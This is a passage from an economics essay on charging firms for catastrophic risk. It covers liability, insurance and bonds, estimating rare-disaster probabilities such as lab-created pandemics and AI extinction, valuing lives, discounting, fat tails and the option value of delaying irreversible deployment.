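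Victims also have to prove who harmed them. The traditional standard is that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not the cause, which works badly when a harm has several possible sources. Suppose that 100 people in a town develop a certain cancer each year and that a new factory's fumes raise the number to 140. The chance that the fumes caused any one patient's cancer is 40 in 140, or 29 per cent. No patient can meet the standard, so the factory pays for none of the 40 extra cancers. If the fumes had raised the number to 250, the chance would be 60 per cent for every patient, and the factory would pay for all 250 cancers, including the 100 it did not cause. A fee equal to the expected harm per ton of fumes would avoid both errors, because nobody would have to decide which patients the factory had made ill.

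Negligence is also hard to prove. In a summary of a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues that victims of an AI disaster could not show that a developer had been careless, because the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside the developer's laboratory. It proposes strict liability, as for blasting or storing explosives. Victims would then not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that the system caused the harm, and the developer would still have to be able to pay. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a document from the same campaign, describes failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. If that is right, many developers could not absorb them either, and strict liability alone would not be enough.

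Firms can deliberately make the problem worse by moving a dangerous activity into a company that owns very little. When it became clear in 1990 that a new American law would in effect remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, at least one oil company reportedly began to transfer ownership of oil in transit to another trader's company. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would reduce shipments to the United States in vessels that they owned or managed. Some of this may have been an intended effect of the law, since a company that expects to pay for spills should ship less oil along risky routes. But if the same oil travels in the ships of a company with fewer assets, a spill is at least as great a danger and less money is available to pay for the damage. The Future of Life Institute similarly complains that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses.

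### Punitive damages for near misses

One way to collect more from a judgment-proof firm is to charge it while it can still pay. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, has written about using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and he discusses this work in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). His best-known suggestion is punitive damages for near misses. After a small accident, the court would make the firm pay for the damage, plus a further sum for the much larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused.

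The sum would have to be very large. Suppose the illustrative firm's carelessness also causes a smaller accident about once every 50 years, with damage of 100 million dollars. Liability for the catastrophe leaves 950 million dollars of expected harm a year uncovered. To collect that through the smaller accidents, a court would have to award 50 × 950 million = 47.5 billion dollars each time, which is 475 times the damage done. Judges and juries might well refuse. The firm could only just pay, and would then have almost nothing left to lose in a catastrophe. If the smaller accidents came once a century, the award would have to be 95 billion dollars, more than the firm owns. If they came once every ten years, it would be 9.5 billion dollars, so this approach works best when smaller accidents are fairly frequent.

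It also works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents prevent catastrophes too. If the 200-million-dollar precaution halves both risks, the firm saves about 500 million dollars a year in expected payments and adopts it. But a last line of defence, which matters only after everything else has failed, does not reduce the number of small accidents, so installing it would save the firm only 25 million dollars. A firm might also find a cheap way to prevent small accidents, or to hide them, without making a catastrophe less likely. Hiding them would be especially harmful because near misses are some of the best evidence about the size of the risk.

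Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model of products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk of harm too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can discourage them from giving the product too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if it reduces research and development, and a well-designed rule can lead to the right amount of research that lowers the product's general risk. But no liability rule achieves full efficiency when the research is aimed at the extreme risk. In the abstract of the 2026 version, published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better. The likely reason, as with the last line of defence, is that extra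 damages for ordinary accidents do not reward a firm for preventing something else.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require the firm to buy insurance against the harm it might cause. The firm will not buy enough by choice, because much of the premium for full cover would go towards losses it would not have to pay if it were uninsured. That share is 70 per cent for Shavell's owner with 30,000 dollars and 95 per cent for the firm that could cause a trillion-dollar loss. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm with assets smaller than the harm never buys liability insurance voluntarily, and a risk-averse firm buys it only if its assets are above a certain level.

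With compulsory full cover at a fair price, the firm would pay a premium of 1 billion dollars a year, which is an ex ante fee calculated and collected by an insurer. If the insurer can see precautions and cuts the premium to 500 million dollars when the risk halves, the firm adopts the 200-million-dollar precaution. If the insurer cannot see precautions, the premium does not depend on them. The firm then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because it no longer stands to lose its own 50 billion dollars. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirms that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot.

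Insurers can usually check whether a firm has installed a safety device. They find it harder to check how well a firm trains its staff, and Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant. The Soviet Union even forbade liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that it would make people careless.

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. If the firm and its insurer together could pay 250 billion dollars, their expected payment would be 250 million a year. Halving the risk would save them only 125 million, which is not enough to justify the precaution. It would be worthwhile for them only if they could pay at least 400 billion dollars between them. Few insurers would promise anything like that. Some major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which Guerreiro and colleagues attribute to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks.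 If no insurer offers the cover, a law that requires it amounts to a ban. The government could sell the insurance itself, but its officials would need the same information to calculate the premium as they would to set a fee.

Firms in the same industry could also insure one another. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that leading AI companies jointly cover damages that one of them cannot pay. Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The article compares these shares to the premiums that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits in the United States, charges banks based on measures of their finances and risk.

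Suppose ten firms with 50 billion dollars each form such a pool. Together they can pay 500 billion, half the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster. If one of them halves its risk, it saves 25 million dollars a year in its own expected payments and saves the other nine 225 million. The total, 250 million, exceeds the precaution's cost, so the other nine would gain by paying the firm to adopt it. Coase's bargaining is more likely to work here than among 8 billion people, because ten companies can meet and each has the expertise to inspect the others. But they would have to let competitors into their laboratories. If a firm's share depended only on its computing power and revenue, taking the precaution would not reduce that share.

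Nuclear operators in the United States already share liability this way under the Price-Anderson Act. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, but the law caps the total. The cap acts as a hidden subsidy equal to the expected harm above it. The illustrative pool can pay at most 500 billion dollars, so a firm with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar loss would receive a subsidy of 500 million dollars a year, which a fee of the same amount would cancel.

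### Minimum assets and assurance bonds

Governments could also restrict a dangerous activity to firms with enough assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that should be allowed to operate. In his example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected harm is only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude some firms willing to pay the $100,000. A requirement based on a trillion-dollar harm would exclude nearly every firm, including those that could easily pay a fee for the risk.

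An assurance bond is a deposit that a firm makes before it starts. The firm gets the money back if it finishes without doing harm, and loses some or all of it otherwise. The firm cannot hide the deposit or give it to shareholders, and the money is still there if the firm closes. Before returning the deposit, the government can also require the firm to show that it did no harm, instead of requiring victims to show that it did. A bond suits a harm of known and modest size, such as an oil well that somebody will have to plug.

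The objection to bonds is that they tie up capital. If, again for illustration, the firm can earn 8 per cent on its money and the deposit earns 3 per cent, a bond of 50 billion dollars costs it 2.5 billion a year, two and a half times the expected harm. The bond also uses up all the firm's assets, so the firm would have to borrow to keep working. Yet the bond puts no more of the firm's own money at risk than ordinary liability does, so taking the precaution still saves the firm only 25 million dollars a year in expected losses. If the harm is a disease that takes 30 years to appear, the government would also have to keep the deposit for at least 30 years.

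Officials could require a smaller bond from a firm that shows it has become safer. If they halved the 50-billion-dollar deposit for a firm that took the precaution, the firm would save 1.25 billion dollars a year in the cost of capital and would certainly take the precaution. But the yearly cost of the bond would then work like a fee that falls with the risk, and officials would have to measure the risk to set the bond. They could instead charge the firm 1 billion dollars directly and leave the rest of its capital in use.

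Shavell also discusses holding a firm's parent company or shareholders liable, and imposing criminal penalties. Extending liability makes more money available for damages, and it reduces the danger if the parent or shareholders can control the firm. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little to lose financially, though prisons are expensive. Both measures may help when a disaster bankrupts a firm but leaves the courts working.

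### When no court would sit afterwards

If a disaster destroyed the society around the firm, nobody would sue. The probability of a suit, q in Shavell's formula, would then be zero, and so would the firm's expected payment, however much money it has. The managers may want to survive, but their own lives are a tiny part of the harm.

This also defeats several of the repairs. An insurer that knows nobody will make a claim has no reason to include the disaster in its premium, even if insurance is compulsory and the insurer is perfectly informed. Firms in a pool would not expect to pay for it either. A firm that has posted a bond loses nothing extra if the government that holds the bond disappears. Parent companies, shareholders and managers would face no trial.

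Punitive damages for near misses can still work, because a court awards them after an accident that everybody survives. A fee can also work, as can a safety rule that the firm has to meet before it starts. In Shavell's 1983 model of liability and regulation, using both is best when liability gives firms a moderately weakened incentive to take care. When that incentive is weak enough, no firm does more than the rule requires, and liability adds nothing. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls regulation of the most advanced AI before any harm occurs "urgently required", with government bodies or neutral experts checking how developers investigate and reduce the risks. Officials could use the same inspections to decide whether a firm had earned a lower fee.

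## Setting a rate for a harm that has rarely or never happened

An inspector who finds new safety equipment in a laboratory still has to decide how much to lower the laboratory's fee. That requires estimates of how much the equipment changes the probability of a disaster and how large the loss would be if one happened. When such a disaster has rarely or never happened, both estimates rest on indirect evidence, which informed people can interpret very differently.

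The firm that could cause a loss of 1 trillion dollars would pay a fee of 1 billion dollars a year at the earlier annual probability of 1 in 1,000. It would pay 100 million dollars at 1 in 10,000 and 10 billion dollars, a fifth of its assets, at 1 in 100.

### What a clean record shows

The firm will probably point out that nothing has ever gone wrong. If the yearly probability of disaster is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot reject solves

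(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty safe years therefore still allow a yearly probability of about 10 per cent. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 1,000, the firm would need 3,000 safe years.

The bound is the highest probability that fits the record, so it is a poor estimate of the actual risk. Charging the firm as if its risk were 10 per cent would mean a fee of 100 billion dollars a year, twice its assets. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the probability as 1/(n + 2) after n safe years, or about 3 per cent after 30. But the rule assumes that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, which is implausible for a chemical depot. With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on that starting assumption.

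Officials can get more data by pooling records from many sites. A hundred depots that each operate safely for 30 years supply 3,000 depot-years, which lowers the bound to 0.1 per cent per depot a year. This works if the depots are alike and do not change. Pooling works badly for AI, because a year without harm from one generation of systems is weak evidence about the next. The record is even weaker evidence about the risk of human extinction. Anyone able to consult it has survived, so it would show no extinction however large the risk had been.

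### Breaking the disaster into steps

Engineers estimate the chance of a disaster that has rarely or never happened by splitting it into steps that happen more often, estimating the chance of each step, and multiplying. Suppose a tank explodes only if two relief valves both fail, and each valve fails 1 time in 1,000 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both valves fail 1 time in a million. But if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause that disables both valves, such as a bad batch of springs, both fail about 1 time in 10,000. The fee should then be about 100 times as high, even though the test records for single valves are the same in both cases.

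Near misses supply data on the early steps toward a rare harm. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, laboratories in the United States filed 639 reports of releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved infected workers, so an official can estimate that about 1.7 per cent of reported releases infect somebody. None of the eleven workers died or infected anyone else. A pandemic depends on spread from an infected worker to other people, and there is little data on that step. Even with no spread in eleven infections, the chance of spread could still be roughly a quarter per infection.

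### The dispute over laboratory pandemics

Two estimates of the risk from influenza research, made from largely the same records, show how much can depend on these steps. In 2012 several groups published experiments that had enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but does not spread easily among them. Supporters hoped the research would help people recognise a dangerous virus early, and critics feared the altered virus would escape.

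*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the chance that a laboratory causes a pandemic in a given year by multiplying the rate of laboratory infections by the chance that one infection spreads worldwide. American laboratories had four infections, all at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest of four levels), in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. In simple models, one infected worker has a 5 to 60 per cent chance of starting a worldwide outbreak. The resulting estimate is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year.

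For the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of the infected. They arrived at an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each laboratory-year. (They print 2 million as the smallest toll for a pandemic that does occur, but their inputs give about 17 million, which is also the figure that fits 2,000 expected deaths.)

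Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had carried out some of the experiments, replied in 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and so put each worker's chance of infection below 1 in 70,000 a year. He then divided by 10 for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, though he said nobody knew how much they actually reduced the risk. He cut the remaining risk by 65 per cent for vaccination, and what was left by 80 per cent for antiviral drugs. For ten workers, this came to less than one infection in a million years.

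He also divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among people.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a worker is infected | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
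| Chance that the infection spreads | 5 to 60 per cent | 0.00025 to 0.003 per cent |
| Chance per year of an infection that spreads | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, answered the first step with the 3/n bound. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still consistent with a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent, barely below the 0.2 per cent they had used. They called the factor of 10, and the factor of 100 for quarantine, arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, since many workers in the original records had vaccines and drugs too.

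Their best argument is that Fouchier's safeguards can fail together, so multiplying their effects as if they were independent makes the risk look far too small. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control, the American public health agency, staff moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. The laboratory's cabinets, vaccines and quarantine do little to protect people in the building that receives the material, so a single mislabelled vial can bypass most of the safeguards at once.

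This makes 33 billion years very hard to believe. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that Fouchier was right, and put the other 1 per cent on a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, should still use an average of about 1 in a million, which is more than 30,000 times his figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby also listed weaknesses in their own range. Their infection rate comes from work with other organisms, often in less secure laboratories, and an altered virus might kill fewer than 1 per cent of the people it infects.

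The American government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the result put the yearly chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States causes a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent, a 50-fold range.

A fee also has to reflect how much a precaution changes the risk, which may be easier to estimate than the risk itself. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 980 other people. Each simulation began with one worker infected with a virus like the original Covid-19 strain. Without routine testing, at least 50 people caught the virus within 100 days in 42 per cent of simulations. Weekly testing reduced this share to 20 per cent with good tests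 and quick isolation, or to 30 per cent under worse conditions.

If the risk of a pandemic falls in the same proportion, weekly testing should earn a laboratory a discount of about 30 to 50 per cent on its fee. Officials could calculate that discount without settling the argument between Lipsitch and Fouchier. But they would not know whether the fee itself was large or trivial, so they could not tell whether the discount was big enough to persuade a laboratory to pay for the tests.

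### Asking experts

The probability of extinction caused by AI can't be calculated from a comparable chain of measured steps, so estimates come mostly from surveys. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10. Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes 1 per cent over roughly the next decade as a conservative starting point and also tries ranges of 0 to 2 and 0 to 10 per cent.

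An official who is unsure of the probability of harm should use the mean of the possible values rather than the median, because expected harm is proportional to probability. If 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 all seem equally likely for the trillion-dollar firm, the mean is 0.37 per cent and the fee is 3.7 billion dollars a year. The median would give a fee of only 1 billion.

Averages are also sensitive to extreme answers. Suppose 99 experts say 1 in 10,000 and one says 1 in 2. The average is then 0.51 per cent, so one expert's answer raises the fee from $100 million to $5.1 billion. Leaving out the outlier would favour the firm, but the official has no track record by which to judge who is right. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts that turn out right or wrong, but experts can't learn to predict extinction this way because it can happen only once.

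Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence that they are right. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* compares two estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction or similar ruin. Participants surveyed at a 2008 Oxford conference put it at 2 per cent before 2100, and the philosopher Toby Ord put it at 3 per cent over a century. Ord worked at the Oxford institute that ran the survey, so the two figures may largely reflect the same arguments.

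### Putting a price on lives

The fee also depends on the size of the loss, and in a catastrophe most of the loss is usually deaths. Economists price them with the value of a statistical life, which is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 100,000 people would pay 100 dollars to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is 10 million dollars, though none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Economists often infer the value from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs.

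According to Jones, American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars. At that value, the trillion-dollar loss in the running example is equivalent to 100,000 deaths, far fewer than the 1.3 million he gives for Covid-19 in the United States.

At the same rate, Lipsitch and Inglesby's expected death tolls imply a fee of between 20 billion and 14 trillion dollars a year for each laboratory. If Fouchier's probability is right and the pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people, a toll he thought unrealistic, the fee is about 420,000 dollars a year. A laboratory could pay only the last of these fees out of its budget.

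The 10 million dollar figure comes from choices about very small risks and may not hold for large ones. If the whole population faces a 1 per cent risk of death, the figure implies a payment of 100,000 dollars per person, more than yearly output per person in the United States (about 85,000 dollars). Jones defends this by noting that the payment would protect perhaps 40 years of life and could be spread over 10 or 20 years. For a 50 per cent risk, the payment would be 5 million dollars, which very few people have.

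The method also treats a one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people die as equal to 8,000 separate deaths, worth 80 billion dollars. Unlike those separate deaths, extinction would leave nobody to raise children or look after what the dead cared about. How much to add for this depends on how much people who would otherwise have been born should count, and market data cannot settle that. Using an American figure for the whole world also overstates what people in poorer countries could pay, but using a lower figure for them would make it cheaper to endanger them.

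Setting a fee for delayed harm also requires a discount rate, the percentage by which a future loss counts for less with each year of delay. The choice of discount rate can affect the fee as much as the probability of the harm does. A trillion-dollar loss in 100 years counts as 370 billion dollars today at 1 per cent, 52 billion at 3 per cent and 7.6 billion at 5 per cent.

A common formula for the rate goes back to Ramsey, whose tax rule appeared earlier:

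discount rate = impatience + risk aversion × growth in consumption.

Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, risk aversion of 2 and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 5 per cent. Four of those five percentage points come from the assumption that people in the future will be richer and so value an extra dollar less. A catastrophe could make them poorer instead. If consumption shrank by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate would be −3 per cent, and a future loss would count for more than the same loss today.

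### What reducing AI's risk would be worth

Jones combined a probability, a value of life and a discount rate to ask how much a country should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for one period. At the end of the period they either die or go on to enjoy the rest of their lives. The best share of income to spend on safety satisfies

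share ÷ (1 − share) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk from spending 1 per cent more on safety. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and comes to about 180, since 10 million dollars is about 180 times the 56,000 dollars that an average American consumes in a year. Using values that he regards as low, Jones gets 0.01 × 1 per cent × 180 = 1.8 per cent, so the best share of income to spend on safety is a little under 2 per cent.

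His full calculation gives a much larger answer. It assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. Safety spending could eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the calculation also includes one future population the size of today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the share rises to 29.5 per cent.

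The result depends heavily on guesses, and no data support the inputs for how well safety spending works. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the best level of spending in the model would be zero, because even the first dollar would cost more than the safety it bought was worth. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them. His claim that current spending is too low is therefore better supported than any particular percentage.

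For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality of about 0.3 per cent. He concedes that there is little reason to think this was the right amount.

These percentages are amounts to spend on safety, so they don't give an official a rate to charge an AI company. Jones only raises the question of whether to tax AI chips, but an official could use his value of life to calculate a fee. If an activity raises the chance of killing 340 million Americans by one in a million, it causes 340 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the fee would be $3.4 billion, not counting deaths abroad.

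In a set of slides, Jones (2025) also asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI-driven economic growth of 10 per cent a year. If doubling a person's income is always worth the same to them, the answer is 33 per cent. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, it falls to 2 per cent or less, because rich people gain little from more goods and have more to lose by dying. If AI also halved death rates, even people with risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because people in the model care only about their own chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. Anyone who also values the survival of humanity should accept a much lower risk.

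### When the expected loss has no limit

So far the loss has been a large but definite number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that some catastrophes may have no such number, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument begins with the value of an extra dollar to people whom a disaster has made poor. With risk aversion of 2, that value quadruples each time consumption halves, so after three halvings the dollar is worth 64 times as much. An economist calculates the average value of a dollar saved for the future by multiplying its value at each possible level of consumption by the probability of that level, then adding the results.

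The sum is finite only if the probabilities shrink fast enough. Each further halving has four times the weight of the last, so if it is a tenth as likely, each term is 0.4 times the one before and the total is finite. If it is a quarter as likely, every term is the same size, and because the terms never end, the total is infinite.

A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman expects one because people have to learn the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. If future consumption, measured in halvings and doublings, followed a bell curve with a known spread, extreme falls would be so improbable that the sum would be finite. Since people don't know the spread, they have to average over many bell curves, including some very wide ones. With only ten observations, a fall of ten estimated standard deviations has a probability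 of about 3 in a million, compared with less than 1 in 100 billion trillion if the spread were known. More data make the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data, each further halving far enough into the tail is almost as likely as the one before it, and the sum still grows without limit.

Taken literally, this result would mean that people should give up nearly everything they have now to secure a little for the future, which Weitzman did not recommend. He assumed a minimum level of consumption, related to the value of a statistical life, and showed that the amount people should give up grows without limit as that minimum falls. The best policy therefore depends on an assumption about the worst outcomes, which nobody can check against data. His less technical paper, *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), describes the probability of a disastrous collapse as non-negligible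 even though nobody can know it objectively.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and the value of a dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. A person who valued consumption that way would give up almost everything to remove the tiniest chance of being left with nothing. People evidently don't value it that way, since they accept the small risks of driving to work.

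Robert Pindyck made a related objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). He argued that the value of an extra dollar must have an upper limit, so its expected value is finite under any distribution. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify even more spending than a fat-tailed one, because moderately bad outcomes may be more likely with thin tails.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from the mathematics of utility near zero. But the official still has to choose a cap on the value of a dollar. In the example where every halving contributes equally, raising that cap from about a million times today's value to about a trillion times roughly doubles the total. With a fatter tail, the cap matters much more. Officials who multiply the number of deaths by 10 million dollars are also imposing a cap, which is partly why the fee is finite.

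### Why catastrophes need a joint budget

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that officials could go wrong by considering each danger separately, even with good figures for every one. An ordinary project is worth doing if its benefits exceed its costs. But when projects are large enough to change how rich a whole society is, the value of each depends on which others go ahead.

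Suppose, with invented figures, that a society faces five dangers. People would give up 20 per cent of their consumption to remove any one of them, and removing it costs 15 per cent, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. In Martin and Pindyck's model with risk aversion of 2, removing one danger is as good as a 6 per cent rise in consumption, after its cost. Removing two is equivalent to an 8.4 per cent rise and removing three to a 7.5 per cent rise, while removing all five leaves people slightly worse off than doing nothing. The net gain eventually falls because each project takes 15 per cent of what remains after the earlier ones, and people value each dollar more as they have fewer left.

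The effect is negligible when all the projects together would cost a small share of income, but it matters for figures as large as Jones's 15.8 per cent. If officials responsible for pandemics, AI and nuclear war each set their fees as though the other two dangers would stay the same, the combined cost of reducing risk could be too high. They would have to estimate the three losses together, or at least agree on how much the whole effort should cost.

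### A proposal to price pathogen research

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed a way to charge for risk despite these difficulties. Gryphon Scientific had put numbers on the risks of altering influenza viruses but could describe the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues found this unsurprising, because an accident follows a sequence of steps that analysts can list, while researchers often cannot say what they will discover.

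They proposed pricing the risk and leaving the scientists who award grants to judge the benefits. A project's budget would include the expected harm to the public alongside salaries and equipment, and reviewers would ask, as they do now, whether the science was worth its cost. This would be close to a Pigouvian fee, and a safer design would make an experiment cheaper.

One way to find the price is to make laboratories buy liability insurance. The other is for a public body to assess the risk, convert the expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, and collect the charge. The public charge has an advantage when someone misuses published research, because a court would struggle to connect a terrorist attack to a particular paper. Gryphon Scientific judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. But a public body would lose no profit if it got the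 price wrong, and interested parties could press it to set a charge that suits them.

Gryphon Scientific put the yearly accident risk for the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, and the deaths from an escaped influenza virus at 4 million to 80 million. (The death estimate was for unaltered strains, so it may not fit altered ones.) Multiplying the two gives a rough expected toll of 80 to 80,000 deaths a year. At 10 million dollars per death, the whole field would owe between 800 million and 800 billion dollars a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention 18 federally funded projects that might have fallen under the American funding pause of 2014. If those were the whole field, each would owe between 44 million and 44 billion dollars a year.

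The range is enormous, but it may still settle some decisions. A project worth 5 million dollars a year should stop whichever end of the range is right. But a much lower value for each life, or a probability near Fouchier's, would reverse that decision. Reviewers who approved a grant could at least see which assumption they were relying on.

Laboratories currently receive a hidden subsidy, because the public bears the damage from their accidents. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site at Pirbright in 2007, farmers, consumers and the government bore the losses, and prosecutors could not show that any party had been negligent. Charging for the risk would take money away from science, so Farquhar and colleagues suggested raising research budgets to compensate. To limit paperwork, they would charge only for the most dangerous work and set one price for each broad category.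 Like any flat fee, this would not reward the safer laboratories. They also foresaw that research might move to countries that did not charge, although they expected many scientists to prefer to stay at leading laboratories.

They also worried that a laboratory would stop reporting accidents and near misses if each report raised its fee. One of their suggestions was that the public body ignore recent accidents when setting the fee. That would protect reporting, but the fee would then stay the same even if a laboratory's accidents showed that it had become more dangerous.

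## How irreversible harm and learning change the fee

An official has to set a fee using the evidence available at the time, but better evidence may arrive later. If a firm can reverse its decision cheaply, starting early does little harm, because the firm can stop if new evidence shows greater harm. Starting early on something irreversible gives up the chance to stop. A fee equal to expected harm leaves out the value of that chance, so it can be too low even when the official has estimated the harm correctly.

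Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, a concept from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop a piece of natural land now or preserve it while people learned what it was worth. Claude Henry described the same effect that year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Economists added "quasi" because they already used "option value" for something that depends on people's dislike of risk, whereas quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

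### Deploying now or waiting

Suppose a firm can deploy a new technology now or one period from now. If the technology is harmless, it earns $10 million in each period. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful. In that case, it earns nothing in the second period and causes an irreversible loss of $60 million to other people. Tests will show whether it is harmful before the second period begins, but by then a firm that has already deployed it cannot prevent the loss.

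| Choice | If harmless (80 per cent) | If harmful (20 per cent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then use the test results | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, then deploy without test results | 10 | −60 | −4 |

Deploying now is worth 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, which is positive, but waiting is worth 8. Both options earn an average of 8 in the second period, so deploying now adds only the first-period earnings of 10, and it brings an expected harm of 12.

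Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

quasi-option value = average value of the best choice made after the news − value of the best choice made before it.

Both terms assume that the firm has not deployed in the first period. Here the first term is 8. The second is zero, because a firm that had waited and learned nothing would do best never to deploy. The quasi-option value is therefore 8. It can never be negative, because a firm can always ignore what it learns.

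An analyst who forgets about learning approves deployment because it is worth 6. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this mistake. With these figures, an analyst who makes it would approve any technology with less than about a 29 per cent chance of being harmful, while one who accounts for learning would approve early deployment only if the chance were below about 17 per cent.

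Waiting is better than deploying now only if the tests detect more than five in six harmful technologies. If they detected half, a firm that waited and then deployed after a clean result would still face an expected harm of 6, and waiting would be worth only 2. The results must also be able to change the decision to deploy. If the firm would go ahead whatever the tests showed, waiting would only cost it a period's earnings.

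### Charging for the lost option

Now suppose the government charges the firm the expected harm of 12 if it deploys early. The firm expects to earn 18, so it keeps 6 after paying the fee. If it waits, it expects to earn 8 on average, because it earns 10 and pays no fee if the technology proves harmless. A firm with no competitors for the opportunity will therefore wait, and the ordinary Pigouvian fee is enough.

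The same fee fails if a rival would take the firm's place. The later earnings then go to whoever deploys first, so waiting is worth nothing to the firm, while deploying still leaves it with 6. The rival has the same incentive, so one of them deploys. To prevent early deployment, the government would have to charge for the lost option, worth 8, as well as the expected harm of 12. This fee of 20 exceeds the 18 that early deployment earns, so neither firm deploys early.

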